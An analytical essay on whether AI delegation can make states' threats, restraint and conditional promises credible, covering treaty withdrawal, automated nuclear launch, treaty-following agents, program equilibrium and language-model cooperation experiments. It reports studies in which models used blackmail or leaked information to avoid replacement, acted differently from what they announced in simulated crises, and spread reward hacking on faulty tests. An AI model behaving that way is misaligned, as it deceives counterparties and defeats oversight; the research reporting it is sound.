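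Under a stronger barrier in the convention, if a state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal can't take effect until the conflict is over. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty doesn't provide for suspension, but its legal barrier couldn't physically stop Ukraine.

Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012, so it would have to make or buy new ones. That would take some time and money, but mines are cheap and the technology is old. Destroying a stockpile binds a state only for as long as it would take to replace it.

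AI agents bound to the convention would have made little difference to the five countries. The agents would have refused to lay mines during the notice period, but would have obeyed orders to lay them once the withdrawal took effect. If a machine follows a treaty only while the state is a party to it, the government can remove the constraint by leaving the treaty. A state could have its machine follow the rule even after withdrawal, but governments that insist on a way out of a treaty for emergencies will probably want one from the machine as well.

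### The return of sanctions on Iran

The snapback clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest existing equivalent of an automatic penalty. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can normally veto sanctions. Under the clause, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party reported a serious violation unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

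Britain, France and Germany reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's fifteen votes. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China for a six-month delay also received four votes and failed. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China opposed their return throughout but could not stop it inside the Council.

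But the process was automatic only in the middle. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits on enriched uranium in 2019, after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. The European governments waited six years to use the clause, until only weeks before it was due to expire in October 2025, and even then they offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran met certain conditions. When the United States tried to use the clause in 2020, most Council members replied that it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

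Governments also had to enforce the restored sanctions, but Russia and China declared their restoration legally void and said they would not recognise it. Some states may therefore refuse to impose a penalty even when no state can veto it.

Suppose similar sanctions would cost A 60 if every state enforced them. If A sees an even chance that anyone will trigger them, and expects them to lose half their effect because some states refuse to take part, the expected penalty is 15. Audience costs and reputation bring the total to 80. A machine that always triggered the sanctions would raise the expected penalty to 30 and the total to 95, still slightly too little to deter A. The machine would also have to improve enforcement, for example by blocking payments in the countries that had agreed to use it.

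Iran could not switch off the snapback clause, because other governments held the power to use it. The clause therefore avoided McCallum's objection, unlike a penalty machine in A's own data centres. It still didn't keep Iran within the limits. By 2019 American sanctions were already doing much of the damage that the clause threatened, so Iran had less to lose.

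## Machines that act automatically and machines that refuse orders

A penalty can fail because a state has little left to lose, as with Iran in 2019, or because it has too much to gain. AI delegation might avoid both problems if a machine could keep a promise without penalising anyone. Schelling's original idea of tying hands, from the 1950s, covers more than penalties. The introduction to *Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) describes it as making a commitment "impossible or excessively costly" to break. A machine that acts by itself or refuses orders might make a breach impossible, while audience costs, reputation and hostages can only penalise it.

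### Removing the choice

Schelling's best-known illustration is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, it no longer matters how brave or reckless the driver without the wheel is.

Carrying out some threats would hurt a state so much that no ordinary penalty for backing down could make them believable. Suppose a rival seizes territory worth 50 to a state. A nuclear strike would win it back but provoke a counterattack that does 1,000 in damage, so the state does better to accept the loss. Striking becomes the better choice only if voters and allies would impose a penalty of more than 950 for backing down.

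A computer that launches automatically makes no such comparison unless someone programs it to, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction*. They quote Reiter, who considers giving a computer this power perhaps the most extreme way to tie one's hands, because a computer is not troubled by genocidal or suicidal acts.

A leader who didn't mind a catastrophe would be as believable as a machine. *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter 2025) considers mad leaders alongside computers and finds that people that mad don't come to power. Sane leaders sometimes pretend to be mad, but pretending doesn't commit them to act. A sane government could install a machine instead.

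The argument also applies to assurances. In the running example, a hostage worth 35 brings the total penalty to 100, which is enough to stop an aggressive State A from exploiting its lead over State B. If advanced AI made that lead worth 300, the hostage would have to be worth 235. A machine that A couldn't bypass would stop A in either case, so B could rely on it without estimating how much A would gain. No other tool has this advantage, and neither would a machine that A could bypass by accepting a loss.

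### Weapons that nobody can recall

A machine removes a choice only if nobody can overrule it at the last moment. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) illustrates what this might require by imagining a plan to replace American soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with robotic sentries. South Korea objects because robots would make a weaker tripwire.

The United States could program weapons in South Korea to strike the North automatically if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. South Korea might still fear that Washington would call off the strike. Leys concludes that the weapons would have to cut all contact with American commanders as soon as the system triggered a strike. A glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war that the United States didn't want.

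Weapons like these also make it harder to promise restraint. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States and China destroy much of each other's communications in a war. The United States has already sent out autonomous submarines to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Two weeks later the countries agree to a ceasefire, but the United States can't contact the submarines. One of them sinks a Chinese cruiser during the peace talks, which China then breaks off.

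This is a problem even for a state that only wants to make threats, because a threat deters only if the target expects to suffer more by defying it than by complying. Suppose the target gains 20 by crossing a border and loses 100 if it is struck. If an automatic system has a 60% chance of striking after a crossing and a 10% chance of striking without one, crossing adds 50 to the target's expected losses, and it stays out. If the chance of a strike without a crossing is 50%, crossing adds only 10, and the target crosses. An automatic threat therefore needs an equally reliable assurance that the machine will not strike if the target complies.

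### Dead Hand

With Dead Hand, the Soviet Union came close to building a fully automatic threat but left the launch decision to a person. Once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the Soviet leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

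Dead Hand therefore moved the decision to launch to that officer instead of automating it, and an American planner would have had to judge what the officer would do. An officer who believed that the leadership was dead and the country under attack would probably have launched, having little reason to hold back, but could still have refused.

Dead Hand also addressed an easier problem than the one Schelling had in mind. Few people doubted that Soviet leaders would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but those leaders might be dead or cut off from their forces. The system made retaliation more certain by protecting the state's ability to respond, so it is weak evidence that automation can make people believe a threat they would otherwise dismiss as a bluff.

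Schwartz and Horowitz write that some form of Dead Hand may still be active. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed a similar system. The American, Chinese, British and French governments have all made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

### Three experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a much harder threat to believe. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

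In one version of the story, people kept control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether they thought Britain should join other NATO forces in crossing it.

| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for crossing the red line |
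|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower, with strong opposition at 20% instead of 10.9% |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 members of the British parliament (MPs), October 2024 | None, at about 39% in both versions | Down about nine points |

Participants in the 2023 study read an explicit statement that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the later studies because a real system might include an override. Each member of the public read one version of the story, while each MP read both in random order.

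The effects are small for a machine that is supposed to remove the choice of whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the changes in opinion as "meaningful but modest". If participants in 2023 had fully accepted that a computer would launch regardless of what Putin wanted, they should have thought a nuclear strike almost certain, but MPs thought it no more likely with automation than without. Many participants may have assumed that somebody would intervene or that the system would fail.

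MPs were nevertheless less willing to cross the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that such an unusual threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down, just as new information can reduce audience costs. If the second explanation is right, the machine worked by making it easier for Britain to abandon its commitment to Estonia, without making Russia's threat any more believable.

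The 2023 study also found that automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points even if NATO stayed out, about as much as it raised the perceived chance of a strike if NATO intervened. By these figures, automation made the situation more frightening but did not make intervention riskier relative to staying out. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident may persuade people to back down, which could explain why opposition still grew. MPs did not expect more accidents with automation.

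Participants in both versions were told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the launch system was on. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an automated threat when they have good evidence that it is real, but they don't test whether anyone would believe Putin's announcement by itself. Citing the research behind Horowitz's talk *When Speed Kills*, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether a state has switched on such a system could weaken its threats. They also point out that if automation helps a state to coerce others, states have a reason to lie about having it.

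### Agents that follow a treaty

A state that uses AI to make a promise of restraint credible needs machines that refuse orders to break it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that would use the text of a treaty to determine which orders to refuse, so states could negotiate the limits on their machines as they negotiate other promises.

Suppose states A and B have agreed not to interfere with each other's air defences, and an official orders one of A's AI agents to map B's radar network. In the simplest design the article describes, the agent would reason in writing before acting.

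1. It looks for possible treaty problems in the goal and in its plan. Mapping radars isn't an attack, but it could be preparation for one.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers what "interfere" could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal, and rank the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
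5. It goes ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

The accepted level of risk for each action must be set carefully because small risks add up. If agents may take any action with less than a 10% chance of being a breach, they could take twenty independent actions with a 5% chance each, and the chance of at least one breach would be 64%.

A full legal analysis before every action would also be expensive. The article suggests that agents could save it for doubtful cases, much as people consult a lawyer only when they are unsure. They could also reuse other agents' reasoning or ask a specialised legal agent. But these shortcuts might help a government cheat, since it could divide a forbidden project into tasks that each looked routine.

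A promise of restraint needs much wider coverage than a threat, because one machine can carry out a threat, but restraint requires A to have no other way of attacking. Suppose A has ten possible ways to attack B, and refusals by AI agents have an independent 95% chance of blocking each one. The chance that they block all ten is 60%. If there is an even chance that A is aggressive, B's risk of being exploited is 20%, so B waits. If A has twenty ways to attack, the chance of blocking them all falls to 36%, the risk rises to 32%, and B attacks.

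*Treaty-Following AI* considers several options for which AI agents a treaty should cover. A treaty could cover only the agents that a state uses for certain tasks, but the government could then give forbidden work to another department. The treaty could instead cover all the state's agents, or every agent operating from its territory. The article concentrates on the narrowest option and leaves aside agents that private companies use.

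B might not be willing to leave them aside. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat people at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A treaty that covered only government agents might do little to reassure observers who think this way.

The article's main practical claim is that treaty-following agents would need less intrusive inspections. To check that a state isn't using its AI systems for a forbidden purpose, inspectors might have to watch what those systems do, and could learn military secrets in the process. The same problem has made earlier arms control agreements harder to reach. If the agents refuse forbidden tasks, inspectors have less reason to watch each task. They would still have to verify that the agents do refuse and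 that A has no others, which could be intrusive too.

Similar agents could help with promises to act. For example, the leading country in AI might promise to share the economic benefits with a country that has fallen behind. Once the gap had grown, the weaker country couldn't enforce that promise. The article suggests that treaty-following agents could make it nearly irrevocable. This would work only if the leader couldn't take control of the payments away from the agents, because an agent's refusal to break a treaty doesn't force anyone else to carry it out.

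### Weapons that only defend

Machines that refused to fight at all would leave A exposed to attack. An active shield, which can fire only in response to aggression, would let A defend itself without being able to strike first. Patell and Guest set three conditions for it to work:

- B has to be confident that the weapon has this limit, that A can't remove it and that A isn't building replacements without it.
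- Active shields have to make up enough of A's arsenal that A couldn't defeat B with the rest.
- Neither side can be able to deceive the shields about whether an attack is under way.

Both sides would have reasons to deceive. A could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and B could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest expect this to complicate negotiations too, because each side will argue for trigger conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

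A simpler rule would be harder to fool. For instance, a missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace, which it could detect from its location alone. But A couldn't use such a missile to retaliate against that rival, so it would lose a threat as well as a means of aggression. A shield that distinguishes attack from defence would let A keep the threat, but that distinction is much harder to make than checking a location.

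An imperfect active shield could still be useful. If a defensive strike would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail, A would have far less to gain by attacking, and B would have less reason to fear an attack.

Patell and Guest also distinguish AI systems that refuse to help with an attack from systems that lack the ability to help. A developer could try to remove dangerous abilities, such as designing powerful new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. This would take deliberate effort, because a system may gain these abilities as a by-product of becoming more capable in general. Mechanisms in AI chips might eventually enforce the limits, but they could take several years to develop.

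Neither approach stops A from using harmless-looking research to build weapons. An AI system that would never design a missile might still invent a more efficient engine, which A's engineers could then put in a missile. To prevent this, the system would have to predict how people might later use its discoveries, and a treaty's text would give it little guidance.

### Whether agents can apply a treaty correctly

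A treaty-following agent has to be competent at legal work. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious international law contest. The arguments received average to superior scores, with a few nearly perfect. Judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

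In a simulated war crimes appeal, OpenAI's GPT-4o relied heavily on precedent, and sympathetic descriptions of the defendant did not sway it. Law students behaved similarly, but professional judges did not. B might prefer the machine's approach, since an aggressive A would probably give a sympathetic account of its own actions.

Models can also give a plausible answer without using the right method. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method for identifying it. Further questioning about how they had reached their answers showed that they had instead searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit organisations. An agent that works this way might handle familiar cases well but make mistakes in new ones.

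These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. But better legal skills would not remove the danger of bias. According to the article, a common training method, which rewards answers people like, can make a model favour its user's position. It can also make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. A's agents might then decide that mapping B's radars was lawful, while B's agents decided it was a breach. A shared tribunal could settle such disputes, but perhaps not before A's agents had acted.

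### Keeping to rules under pressure

An agent that understands a rule may still break it. Patell and Guest describe reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem because users have often persuaded AI systems to do things their developers had tried to prevent. Agents may also break rules when no user wants them to. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models faced replacement by a newer version or found that their company's goals had changed. Some used blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct orders not to.

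In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one.

The announcements matched the actions about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for Gemini and between 72% and 75% for the other two models. Claude's reliability fell sharply when it took more serious action.

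| Severity of Claude's action | Did what it had announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The low range included conventional attacks and nuclear posturing, and the high range included large nuclear campaigns. A rival that trusted Claude because of its behaviour in the low range would have been badly surprised later. Claude's opponents did not adjust, although their records of earlier turns showed the pattern.

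Deadlines also changed how models behaved. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and then acted with restraint. Opposing models treated its signals as credible and exploited its restraint, and it lost all four of its games against them. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

Payne's models were free to bluff, and newer models have since replaced them, so the results don't show that an AI agent would break a rule its developers had trained it to follow. But they give B a reason to test A's agents in severe crises and under deadlines, because agents that behave well in calmer conditions may not behave as well under pressure. GPT-5.2's losses also suggest that a reputation for restraint can invite aggression, which is an argument for active shields over machines that refuse to fight at all.

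### Cheating that spreads between agents

A state would probably use large teams of agents, and an agent that follows a rule when working alone may break it in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass this test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

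When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the record marked nearly all of them as rejected. Of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record, 59 still went on to cheat. They may have used the record to learn how to cheat as well as whether cheating was allowed, since it showed them code that passed the test.

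Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on every turn, and the system didn't mark any work as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The spread of cheating would undermine any safeguard that large teams might provide. Suppose an attack on B needs the cooperation of ten agents, and A can't replace any that refuse. If each agent had an independent 7% chance of cooperating, the chance that all ten would cooperate would be close to zero. If each had a 94% chance because it had seen others break the rule, the chance would be 54%. The risk of exploitation would then be 27%, right at B's limit. Cheating on a programming test is very different from attacking a country, so the percentages don't carry over. The example shows only how much safety depends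 on agents deciding independently.

An aggressive A might exploit this weakness without retraining its agents. It could show them a record of earlier treaty violations that the system had apparently accepted. A might have to get an AI agent to write the false examples, because in one comparison 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

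Honest agents could help stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat without any warning. When one honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

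Replacing an agent with a new one also reduced cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, not much higher than the 32% among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. A treaty could require states to restart their agents regularly, though this would make long military or diplomatic tasks harder.

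Most of Vaid's experiments began with a cheat the experimenters had planted, and all of them involved programming, so they don't show how often agents would start breaking rules in government work. But in some conditions, agents cheated without any example. When agents working alone learned that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A government could create a similar incentive by judging its agents only on whether they completed their missions.

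Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 always followed the rule. It reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. B would therefore need evidence about the specific model A uses, gathered in the kind of team A intends to deploy.

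## Promises that depend on the other side's program

A state whose machines will not attack may be exploited, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's simulated crises. A state may therefore want to hold back only if its rival does too, but when both must choose at once, neither can see what the other will do. Two computer programs that could read each other's code before acting might solve this problem. This is the clearest candidate for something that AI delegation can do and that audience costs, reputation and hostages cannot.

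### Why both sides defect

Suppose states A and B must each decide, once and at the same time, whether to build a new weapon. Both would rather neither had it than both did, but each would most like to be the only owner. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where holding back is cooperating and building is defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
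| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better to defect whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If a machine forced A to cooperate, B would still defect and collect 5. To produce mutual cooperation, a promise has to depend on what the other side has promised.

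### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Suppose each state lets a program choose for it, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. Both states could submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

Two copies of this program cooperate, so each state gets 3. If A submits a different program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither state gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the states meet only once and nobody punishes cheating. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard published versions of the idea in 1984 and 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz named it "program equilibrium" in 2004.

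The other tools change what A gains by defecting. Here the payoffs stay the same, but A can no longer defect while B cooperates, because B's program would recognise any program that would do so as different.

The rule is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Two governments that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly defect against each other, even if both wanted to cooperate.

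### Proofs and simulations

One fix is for a program to check what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), the basic program cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. This reasoning can be carried out within the formal system, so by Löb's theorem the system can prove that both programs cooperate, and each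 program cooperates when it finds the proof.

A program of this kind will also never cooperate with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

However, proofs about programs are hard to find. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out how a small collection of simple programs would play against one another. Their computer-checked proofs are about 159,000 lines long, mostly written by AI, and the outcomes of some pairings still depend on an open problem in logic. Running the programs' proof searches would take an impractical amount of computing.

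Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler fix in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If the other program is of the same type, it may start its own simulation, but each program in the chain may cooperate outright, which ends the chain. If the probability of cooperating outright is 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy that move.

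A program that always defects gets 5 on the one occasion in ten when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright, and 1 the rest of the time. Its average is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4,

compared with 3 for cooperating. The design is slightly exploitable, but not enough to make exploiting it worthwhile.

Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the two repairs are also compatible, since his program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other. Two states would therefore not have to agree on a single design.

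DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, observe that a program that could tell when it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. With three players, each program also has to simulate two others and starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations grows without end (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that the simulations stop together.

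### What reciprocity clauses already do

Conditional promises are much older than computers. In an ordinary contract, each party's commitment depends on the other's, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues point out in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions an agreement among American states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. It takes effect only once states with a majority of the electors have joined, so no state has to go first. Many treaties similarly come into force only after enough countries have ratified them, and a country can often suspend its obligations if another commits a serious breach.

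These clauses respond to what a state has signed or already done, whereas a program could respond to what the other program is going to do. The difference matters little if the states will deal with each other for years. Suppose A and B play the same game every year under a treaty that lets each retaliate permanently after a breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 to A, while cheating is worth 14, because A gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year. The treaty is therefore enough to keep A cooperating, provided that B would notice a breach.

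But if A could disarm B with a single surprise attack, B would have no chance to retaliate later. Programs that read each other would add the most in such cases, because a response under a treaty would come too late.

### Secrets that a state reveals only to a bound rival

Programs might also help with Fearon's other cause of war, private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which a strong country can't safely prove its strength. The version below keeps the structure of their example but uses invented figures.

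A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and A offers B a share. War would cost each side 10. B would have a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so a strong B expects 60 from fighting and a weak B expects 20. A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak.

If A offers 60, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 20. The low offer is worth 50 to A on average, so A makes it, and they go to war if B is strong.

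B could let A's inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. A would then offer 60 and make a surprise attack on the weak point, in which B would lose 15. B would be left with 45, less than it expects from war, so a strong B refuses the inspection and fights.

With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals the information only if A's program will offer a strong B 65 and will never attack the weak point. A strong B then gets 65 instead of 60, and A gets 35 instead of 20. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, programs like these can always support a settlement that wastes nothing.

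This device is useful when a state cannot prove its strength without exposing a weakness. Otherwise, a strong B would reveal its strength, and A would conclude that a B that stayed silent was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems themselves may pose this problem, since showing a rival a system's code or weights could reveal how to attack it.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a possible way to build part of such a device. An AI agent would examine the secret inside secure hardware, which would delete the information if the parties reached no agreement. Deletion protects B if talks fail, but if they succeed, B must still rely on A's program to carry out its side of the deal and on A having no other way to use what the program learned.

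### Unfair bargains

Conditional programs make cooperation possible but not certain. Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for two-player games. With a rich enough set of conditional commitments, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state can secure a payoff of 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can much less equal arrangements. For example, A's program might require a lottery with a 60% chance that A defects while B cooperates, and a 40% chance that both cooperate. A would average 4.2 and B only 1.2. If A's program defects against any program that doesn't follow the lottery, B does better to follow it, because B would otherwise get at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

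The technology that makes assurances believable can do the same for extortion. Suppose A could do 30 worth of damage to B, but would lose 5 by doing so, and demands 20 to refrain. B could ordinarily dismiss the threat, because carrying it out would leave A worse off. If a program will carry it out automatically, B does better to give A the 20 than to lose 30.

B could protect itself with a program that never pays, as long as A reads that program before making its threat, because A would then gain nothing by threatening. But if A commits first, B's best reply is to pay. Each state therefore has a reason to commit before reading the other's program, which defeats the purpose of conditional promises.

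### Demands that clash

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that this incentive could lead to a "commitment race" between states making incompatible commitments. Kalai and colleagues illustrate incompatibility with two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, because each shop's price depends on the other's final price. Kalai and colleagues avoid such contradictions by making each commitment depend on the text of the other, so every pair of commitments has a definite result.

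A definite result may still be a bad one. Suppose A and B are dividing another territory worth 100, and each program either demands 60 or compromises. If both compromise, they get 50 each. If only one demands 60, the other accepts 40. If both demand 60, they fight and get 30 each. Each state would like to be the only one whose program demands 60, but if both install such a program before reading the other's, they go to war.

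Making the clash less destructive can leave both states worse off by making clashes more frequent. If neither state knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 60 half the time and receives 45 on average. If a clash left each side with 35 instead of 30, each would demand 60 two-thirds of the time, and the average would fall to about 43.

To avoid this, researchers have proposed "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the programs' instructions that leave no party worse off than the original instructions would have. In this example, the programs would choose their demands exactly as if a clash still meant war, but if their demands did clash, they would settle for the milder outcome. Each state would then average about 46. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other,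 and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) to commitments that the parties can verify afterwards.

The gain is small here because the milder outcome is still wasteful. The gain also depends on neither government secretly making its program more aggressive once war is ruled out. These proposals do little about unfairness, since a state that would have given way to a stubborn rival would still give way.

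### Experiments with language models

The theory concerns short programs with exact rules that can be read directly, but no one can read a language model's behaviour from its weights. Recent experiments have tested several substitutes for reading the weights.

Models can write short programs to act for them and read the ones that other models write. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such code. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better.

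Even 88% accuracy might be enough in the one-shot game. If two programs are written to cooperate with any program that will do the same, but each has an independent 12% chance of misreading the other and defecting, their average payoff would be about 2.9 each. A disguised defector would have to fool its opponent about 47% of the time to do as well. But a state that wanted to cheat would design its code to mislead, and most of the test strategies were not written to do that.

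Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models to deceive their opponents. When they simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, both cooperative and deceptive types could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so being able to read each other's code did not reliably drive out deception. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, models that simply maximised their own score displaced both types.

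Another substitute is to tell each model how similar the other is to it, a loose version of the rule about identical programs. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

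But Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 became more cooperative as the similarity score rose, even when the researchers said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. A rival could exploit such a model with a meaningless certificate of similarity.

States might prefer rules written in ordinary language, as treaties are. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine strategies in prose for a game in which one player decides whether to share a sum of money or keep it all. A language model read both players' strategies and applied the decider's. The most successful strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. Always keeping the money came last, just behind always sharing.

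Three leading models applied these prose rules almost identically. Each pair agreed on 94% to 98% of the 81 decisions and disagreed only in borderline cases. But two well-meant rules still led both sides to keep the money when paired with each other. One rule was to share with no one who rewarded exploiters, and the other was to share with no one who took from the unconditionally generous. Two governments could get the same result if they defined a trustworthy partner in principled but different ways.

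### How conditional delegation compares with reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. Six models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. In one version, players could hand their choice to a mediator that followed a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone else had also handed over their choice. In another, they could sign contracts that automatically moved points between them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first when all six models were equally common and then after the more successful ones had spread.

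| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 23% to 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst of the four remedies, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of them can in theory support full cooperation. Giving players a fuller history, including how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, reduced cooperation from 32% to 23%. This supports the view that conditional delegation can succeed where reputation is weak. But repeated play did almost as well as the mediator once the less successful models became rare, so states that expect to deal with each other for a long time may gain little from delegating.

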